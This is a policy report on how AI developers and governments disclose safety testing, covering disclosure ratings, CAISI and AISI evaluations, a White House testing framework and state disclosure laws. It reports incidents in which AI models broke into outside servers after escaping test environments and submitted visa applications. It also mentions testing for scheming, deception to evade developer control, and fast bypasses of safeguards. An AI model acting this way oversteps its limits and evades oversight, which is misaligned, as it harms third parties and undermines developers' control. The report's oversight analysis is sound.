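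The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

### Grades from an expert panel

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas of safety. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey it sent to the companies. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

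Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The table compares these grades with the other two ratings for companies that appear in at least two of the three.

| Company | Disclosure, 2025 (out of 100), Wan and colleagues | Safety framework, overall | Safety framework, sharing of test results | Expert grades, 2026 (A = 4.0), Future of Life Institute |
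|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | 77% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | 64% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 41 | 20% | 43% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | No framework | No framework | 0.87 |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | 21% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No framework | No framework | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 18 | No framework | No framework | 0.33 |
| Amazon | 39 | 18% | 21% | Not graded |

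Wan and colleagues also print lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) in one passage, but those don't fit the averages they report.

Anthropic comes first in every column, but the ratings differ on other companies. DeepSeek has a slightly higher disclosure score than Meta but a much lower grade from the experts. It earned disclosure points by releasing its model's files and disclosing more than most companies about the computing behind the model. It published very little about risks, the experts' main concern.

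The institute also grades companies on information sharing, but this grade is a poor guide to how much a company publishes about its tests. Two of the ten indicators are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could publish every test it runs and still lose marks for disagreeing with that policy. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. All three got a C+ for risk assessment, where the experts considered the tests themselves.

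The top companies' scores have changed little since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out that July. Anthropic went from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01. The institute has since added indicators and a new member to its expert panel, so changes this small may mean nothing. xAI's score fell by almost half, from 1.23 to 0.65, which is harder to dismiss. It fell partly because of how xAI's products behaved, and the experts cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children.

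The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Outsiders could see the retreat because the companies had published their pledges. If a company weakens a rule it never published, only its staff will know.

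Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied to the institute's survey, and their answers are public. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't reply. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't reply either.

The experts gave failing grades for risk assessment to four companies that had published almost nothing about it. Like Grossman's buyers when a box has no label, they assumed the worst. This may encourage companies to publish, but readers can't tell from the grade whether a company did no tests or did them and kept the results private. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to separate poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. The grades may therefore be too low for a careful but secretive company and too high for a careless one with a well-written report.

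### System cards as evidence

System cards are among the main sources for the experts' grades on testing, and they vary a lot between companies. Two experts thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own and whether it secretly works against its developer's intentions (scheming). Google DeepMind's cards gave less detail. Meta left out tests of manipulation, and xAI published no data on whether its model could speed up AI research.

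The most useful details in a system card are often about how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't do enough to bring it out. Leading developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and give the model extra software tools. If a card reports a low score without describing this work, readers can't tell why the model failed.

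Human uplift trials provide some of the strongest evidence of whether a model gives novices dangerous help, but according to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run one on the flagship model that the experts assessed. Without one, a claim that a model gives novices no dangerous help has to rest on less direct evidence, such as the model's answers to test questions.

Even precise numbers can be hard to interpret, because few companies say in advance what number would be too high. Eight of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds. Many use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. None sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get around them.

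OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, which covers AI that improves itself. A model crosses it by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. An outsider with the right data could check whether that had happened. But if a framework says only that the developer will act when a model provides "meaningful uplift", and a system card reports a score of 60% on a virology test, the developer can decide after seeing the score whether 60% counts.

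Some developers publish documentation late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4. Customers of both companies made decisions about these models without information that other developers usually provide at release.

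### Models used only inside the company

Developers usually publish a system card because they are releasing a model, so a model used only internally has no release to prompt one. The disclosure scores also miss these models. Wan and colleagues ask whether a company tested for risks before release and published the results at release, so a company can get full marks on that question without disclosing anything about the models only its staff use.

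Internal models can be dangerous before any customer has access to them. Staff could use one to help build its successor, and thieves could steal it. The Future of Life Institute notes that by mid-2026 companies had models they considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks that used them.

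OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing relates to internal use. It indicated that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that it assess the risks before such use. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism by not answering. This gives companies another reason not to answer in the future.

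Other disclosures about internal use are mostly general. Google DeepMind has added internal use to its safety framework, and California law requires large developers to cover it in theirs. Wan and colleagues found that seven of 13 companies described the stages of a release. Google, for example, says it may begin with internal tests, then give access to trusted outsiders, and then to a small share of its users. That gives the order of the stages, but not how long staff used a particular model before outsiders tested it, or what went wrong during that time.

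### Research papers, computing power and staff

Companies also publish research papers on safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI and, with help from an OpenAI model, classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research.

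The universities produced 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383, but safety made up a slightly larger share of the companies' total output. The exact shares are uncertain because the published totals don't add up. The table of results lists 8,261 papers on generative AI, while the other published total is 9,439. The difference of 1,178 equals the number of safety papers, so the researchers either counted those papers twice in the larger total or left them out of the smaller one. Depending on which they did, safety made up 15% or 18% of the companies' papers and 12% or 13% of the universities'.

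The companies' papers are cited far more often. Strauss and colleagues count 119,845 citations for 1,527 company papers on generative AI and 78,858 for 3,578 university papers, splitting credit for joint papers by the number of authors from each institution. That is about 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper. For safety papers alone, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have far more citations than any of the six universities. Citations don't measure quality, though, because researchers who use a company's model will often cite the paper that introduced it, whatever they think of the paper.

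Company research has increasingly focused on pre-release work, mainly testing models and training them to behave as intended. Research on bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-stakes uses and problems such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders can't study deployed systems properly because the companies hold the data, including conversation logs, incident reports and internal performance measures. That is a plausible reason for the low university figure, but academics may also have less interest in these subjects or more trouble getting funding for them. The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some.

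Some companies publish data on real-world use of their models. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this because it has released findings from one million consumer conversations. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, the tool Anthropic built to analyse conversations, covers only people who use the company's own app. It leaves out businesses that connect the model to their own products, which may lack the app's safeguards.

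Counts of papers have a similar weakness to the disclosure scores, because they don't distinguish a company that does no research on persuasion from one that does a lot but keeps it private. The counts can also make a company look less open than it is. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which contain much of what companies publish about their own tests, and didn't collect papers from Meta's website.

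The companies can do more research partly because they have more computing power and larger specialist teams, but they disclose little about either. Among the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used to build their models and what the models cost, which was about $10 million for IBM and $7–8 million for Writer. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organizational chart of the teams behind their flagship models.

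A well-funded university might be able to raise $10 million to build a model like IBM's and study it from the inside, but it could not raise enough to build a frontier model.

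## What government testers know and what they release

Governments can ask developers for access to frontier models, which universities can't afford to build. The American and British testing institutes have both tested models before release, and have run some with the safeguards disabled. Nobody else outside the companies is better placed to confirm or correct what developers publish. The institutes choose how much of what they find to make public, and in the United States the White House now has a say too.

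### The American testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That November and December, it and the UK's AISI released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

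On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A Commerce Department spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the older partnerships "ongoing". Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson specified which terms had changed.

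The agreements let officials test models before and after release. Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions that have reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some testing can happen in classified settings, but the evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the agreements from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link at first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site.

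CAISI is small for this amount of work. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The agency has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

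### More than 40 evaluations, at least seven public reports

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Some writers have mistaken this count of completed tests for a count of published ones. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for instance, credits the centre with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

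The public record is much shorter. CAISI and its predecessor have published at least seven assessments of particular models, five of them before the May announcement.

| Published | Model | Developer | Testing agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with AISI | Anthropic | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1, with AISI | OpenAI | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | None announced |
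| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | None announced |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | None announced |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | None announced |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with AISI | Moonshot AI | None announced |

Seven is a minimum, because NIST has given no total for published evaluations. The table leaves out CAISI's papers on method. NIST's list of the centre's news includes one such paper, on the statistics of evaluating language models.

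The seven reports CAISI has published should not all be counted among its 40 evaluations. NIST gave the figure of 40 right after describing the agreements with developers, and it wrote of "such evaluations". Taken literally, that phrase excludes the evaluations of Chinese models, so only two of the seven reports would belong to the 40, and CAISI would have kept about 95% of its evaluations under the agreements private. If NIST meant evaluations of any kind, the private share by May was closer to 88%.

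All five assessments since 2024 are of Chinese models. This has innocent explanations. CAISI relies on American developers for access to their unreleased models, and those developers may not want the results published, whereas it does not need DeepSeek's cooperation. Its mandate also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries. But a government that wants the world to buy American AI also benefits from publicising the faults of Chinese models, and has no similar incentive to publicise those of American ones.

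CAISI's reports on Chinese models are still useful, partly because they show what a detailed public evaluation looks like. To test DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI downloaded the model's files and ran them on rented chips. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check that a setup mistake wasn't lowering the results. It concluded that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. CAISI also measured Kimi K2 Thinking's "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score", which few developers would test for.

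CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. It appeared harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST (2026) pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however good those are.

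UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also contains striking public evidence about American models. One of the two tests it covers, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most cyber-capable models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

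The second test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Two models that companies had already released finished six and seven attempts out of ten. The results don't carry over directly to a well-guarded company, because the network had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

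The institutes report that they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so customers would meet refusals that the testers did not. The figures therefore describe what the models could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. Legislators would want to know this about a frontier model, and it was made public as a point of comparison in a report about a Chinese one.

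### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, five weeks before CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment. The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a separate "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The agencies use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

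Trump also ordered a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether its model is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. Selected "trusted partners" can then get access before the public. The White House had earlier considered 90 days, according to a summary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the government must also protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of the models it reviews. The firm, which advises companies, considers those protections critical for developers worried about requests for public disclosure.

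The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The White House went further in a social media post, denying that it was overseeing AI models at all and calling such oversight "government overreach". Daily, Halse and colleagues quote the post in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The lawyers summarised on Mondaq were less sure that companies would feel free to refuse, since refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation.

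On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that is suing the government over these records. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A competitor that saw this happen would probably hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

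The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that all three agencies can do the job. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million.

The order also changed who can check the testing. CAISI belongs to a standards agency, whose staff publish their methods and argue about them with outside scientists. A classified benchmark doesn't get that outside criticism. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials have applied it to one company's model but not to a competitor's. The agencies do have a strong reason to keep the test tasks themselves secret.

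### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

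The instruction reportedly came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The paper's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied any of this, but told the paper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

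Fear of misuse can justify withholding working attacks, but it's a weak reason to stop every report.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's involvement and didn't ask for sensitive findings to be released. He argued that public results help outside researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

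Three weeks later CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment, and the Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. Either the June instruction never covered Chinese models, officials relaxed it, or the original report overstated it. The first explanation fits the evidence best, because both assessments are of Chinese models and no report on a named American model came out alongside them. If that explanation is right, the pause applied mainly to the results the public was already least likely to see.

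New results then seem to have stopped appearing. The institutes updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August, and in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on the centre's page at NIST. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, since the centre still issues guidance on how to run tests, but it matches the record on results. Members of Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August. By then OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which doesn't fit the assumption that developers are responsible for the lack of results.

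The AP's report that the centre's staff now answer informally to a White House office is based on accounts from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. If the former officials are right, the office that wants fewer publications may also be directing the people who would write them. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Raman, the acting director, also runs NIST.

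### A framework that only some companies have seen

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had met the deadline. The official wouldn't describe the contents, and reportedly said that just because something was unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies in Washington. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to unnamed sources cited in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would promote it at a public event later in the month, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to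 Semafor (*White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*).

The White House didn't answer Semafor's question about its reasons. According to the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The second reason is unconvincing because government agencies routinely publish drafts, as NIST does to get comments on its testing guidance.

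The national security argument for secrecy is harder to dismiss, but it applies to some parts of the programme more than others. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Knowing how many days officials have to review a model, or how a company can appeal, would not help anyone build a weapon. A framework could also contain more sensitive details, such as the level of ability that triggers a review, but officials could redact those.

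Secrecy could also weaken the framework. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the August meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew nothing about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". In a September letter obtained by Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. They included groups that want stricter AI regulation and groups that want almost none.

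### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, the non-profit that later sued, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury, Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It covered the text of the framework, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also covered the terms, members and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July.

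Cairncross's office replied ten days later that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists its filings, which include sworn statements from people who say they need the records.

In its complaint, Protect Democracy alleges that neither the public nor Congress has seen the rules, and that officials have named no law that authorises the review. It argues that the records will soon be out of date, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each may go through the review before a court can rule. It also contrasts the government's silence with OpenAI's disclosure of a July incident in which the company's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report about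 six weeks later.

Protect Democracy doesn't ask for the classified benchmarks, and its case depends on separating them from the framework. The order gives this distinction some support because Trump described the benchmarking process as classified but did not use that word for the framework.

Within two weeks, the science office produced the first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel expected the two sides to agree soon on a schedule for producing more records.

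Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal letter of 30 October and the attached index, in which the government had to list each record and its reason for withholding it. By then Protect Democracy had narrowed its request and was no longer asking for a list of participating companies.

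| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

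The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. That exemption protects only information the government has properly classified. Someone may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. The claim about internal deliberations also has a weakness, because officials had already gone through a version of the framework with some of the companies it was meant to cover.

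The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. It says the names come from customer lists that developers supplied in confidence, and a developer could lose business if competitors saw its list. But this argument doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing the partners.

Despite the refusal, the index shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were sending labs the names of approved customers from June, more than a month before the framework existed. It also shows that when Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the two programmes, the only record the government identified was a draft order from before Trump signed the final one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the claims in the documents it reviewed, so for now they are only the government's position.

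### What the British institute releases

AISI has never promised to publish everything. In early 2024 the UK government said the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish a selection of results without proprietary or sensitive material. This policy leaves the institute a lot of discretion, but it was announced in advance, whereas the American pause became public through a leak.

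The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, shows how the policy works. AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A legislator can use such figures to see how fast abilities and defences are changing. They are much less useful for checking a company's system card, because that requires results for the specific model.

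AISI also publishes some findings on individual models, including the Kimi K3 report with CAISI. These findings became more valuable after CAISI stopped publishing its own. Both institutes had been testing the same American companies' models, so AISI could still inform the public about them when CAISI couldn't.

The White House reportedly put this at risk in September by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to make AISI wait for new models. A delay of a few weeks could have prevented the institute from warning a developer before release, when a warning does the most good, even if AISI could still test the model eventually. It would also have let Washington decide when an ally's testers could start work.

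AISI published findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so it could still test and report on a leading American model that month. The date alone doesn't show whether it had the model before release. Now that the administration has reportedly dropped its request, AISI's access again depends only on the companies' consent, but the companies have seen that the White House may object. Washington also has stronger tools than a request, such as the June order to Anthropic, which cut off the company's users worldwide.

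### What governments without an agreement can see

CAISI's work on Chinese models shows that a government can learn a great deal about a model without the developer's help if the model's files are public. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro however it liked and for as long as it liked, and DeepSeek could not stop it or influence what it published.

Kimi K3 was harder to test because the institutes published their first results four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the files. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a few cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

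Most governments are in a worse position than this with the leading American models, whose files never become public. If Brazil's cybersecurity agency wanted to know whether a new American model could break into the country's banks, it could buy the product and try, but the safeguards would be on. If the model refused, the agency would learn only that the safeguards held against its own attempts, not what the model could do for a criminal with a better way around them. It could test an open-weight model instead, but that would only show what closed models could do some months earlier. The agency also couldn't start testing the new model until its release, when trusted partners may have already had weeks to find and fix flaws in their own software.

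The international network of testing institutes helps its members with methods. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. This list can help a small institute run better tests, but the institute still needs access to a model.

China has more power over its developers than the United States or Britain has claimed over theirs. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. An official technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model can pass without anyone checking whether it helps novices make a pathogen. The authorities publish the names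 of registered services but not their test results.

These powers don't extend to American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Chinese officials can't legitimately use them as freely as an ordinary customer in Brazil can. American officials can download most of China's best models and test them however they like.

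## What disclosure laws require and who receives it

Until recently, American law let AI developers decide what to publish about the dangers of their models. Three states have now passed laws limiting that choice. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the audits under SB 315 start a year later. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

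The three state laws share a lot of wording. New York lawmakers replaced much of their bill with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

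The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model has to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The laws therefore don't require a company to publish anything about whether its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

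### Who gets which document

The table is based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the EU's AI Act and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. "Summary only" means the public gets a summary. "Regulator only" means the company files information with officials that the public doesn't see.

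| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, §22757.12(a) | Public, §1421(1) | Public from 2028, §10(a) | Summary only, Measure 10.2 |
| Evaluation results | Summary only, §22757.12(c)(2) | Summary only, §1421(3)(b) | Summary only, §10(c)(2) | Summary only, Measure 10.2 |
| Assessments of models used internally | Regulator only, §22757.12(d) | Regulator only, §1422(2) | Regulator only, §10(e) | Not required |
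| Incident reports | Regulator only, §22757.13(c) | Regulator only, §1422(3) | Regulator only, §15(c) | Regulator only, Article 55(1)(c) |
| Audit reports | Not required | Not required | Public with redactions from 2028, §10(d)(4) | Not required |

None of the three states requires developers to give officials their full test results. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It sets no minimum level of detail and lets developers put the summaries in a system card, so the better system cards probably met the standard already. The summaries cover only the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so a developer whose framework calls for few assessments has little to summarise.

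A developer must publish its report before or when it "deploys" a model, which under SB 53 includes making the model available to any third party for use. If a company gives a new model to the "trusted partners" in the White House's voluntary framework, it arguably must publish its report that same day, weeks before general release. The company could reply that the definition excludes access given mainly for evaluation, and that this is why the partners have the model.

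SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable (§22757.12(e)). The economic models of disclosure assume that sellers can't lie. This rule makes that assumption more realistic, but it does much less to stop companies from withholding information.

### Who decides what to black out

All three states let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The rules are in §22757.12(f) in California, §1421(5) in New York and §10(g) in Illinois.

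The laws don't list embarrassment as a reason to redact a result, but the company decides what to redact, and nobody has to approve the redactions before publication. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Illinois law lets developers use discretion over which redactions are necessary. Only the attorney general can bring a case under these laws, so a journalist who suspects abuse can't sue.

Of the three laws, only Illinois's guarantees someone outside the company access to unredacted material. Auditors get the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy. §15(f) exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests, although the law doesn't require developers to give them one.

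Auditors check compliance with the law's requirements, so they could find that a company had perfectly followed a weak framework. The first reports may also be slow to arrive. Large developers must start hiring auditors in 2028, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

### Internal models and incidents

These laws introduce a reporting requirement that covers models only a developer's staff use. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the state's office must agree to it. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries in California and Illinois, and New York has a similar rule.

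In California, developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same narrow way. Theft of a model's files or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

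Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 probably fall outside this definition. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Unless the models also deceived their developers in the way the law describes, nobody seems to have had to report these cases to California. The public learned about them because the companies chose to disclose them.

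The federal government has asked for more. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. No state law would treat visa applications as a critical safety incident. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's plan for a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first official meeting reportedly included no discussion of new laws or rules. A company that ignored the demand would risk a response from the White House, but it would not necessarily have broken a law.

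### Public-records exemptions and yearly totals

Anyone who asks can usually get reports that a state office has received, but all three legislatures blocked public access to these reports. California exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and employees' reports from its Public Records Act (§22757.13(f)). The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such a limit, and the legislature said that publishing the reports could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. That is true of some reports, but the exemption covers all of them, including one about a flaw that the company fixed a year ago.

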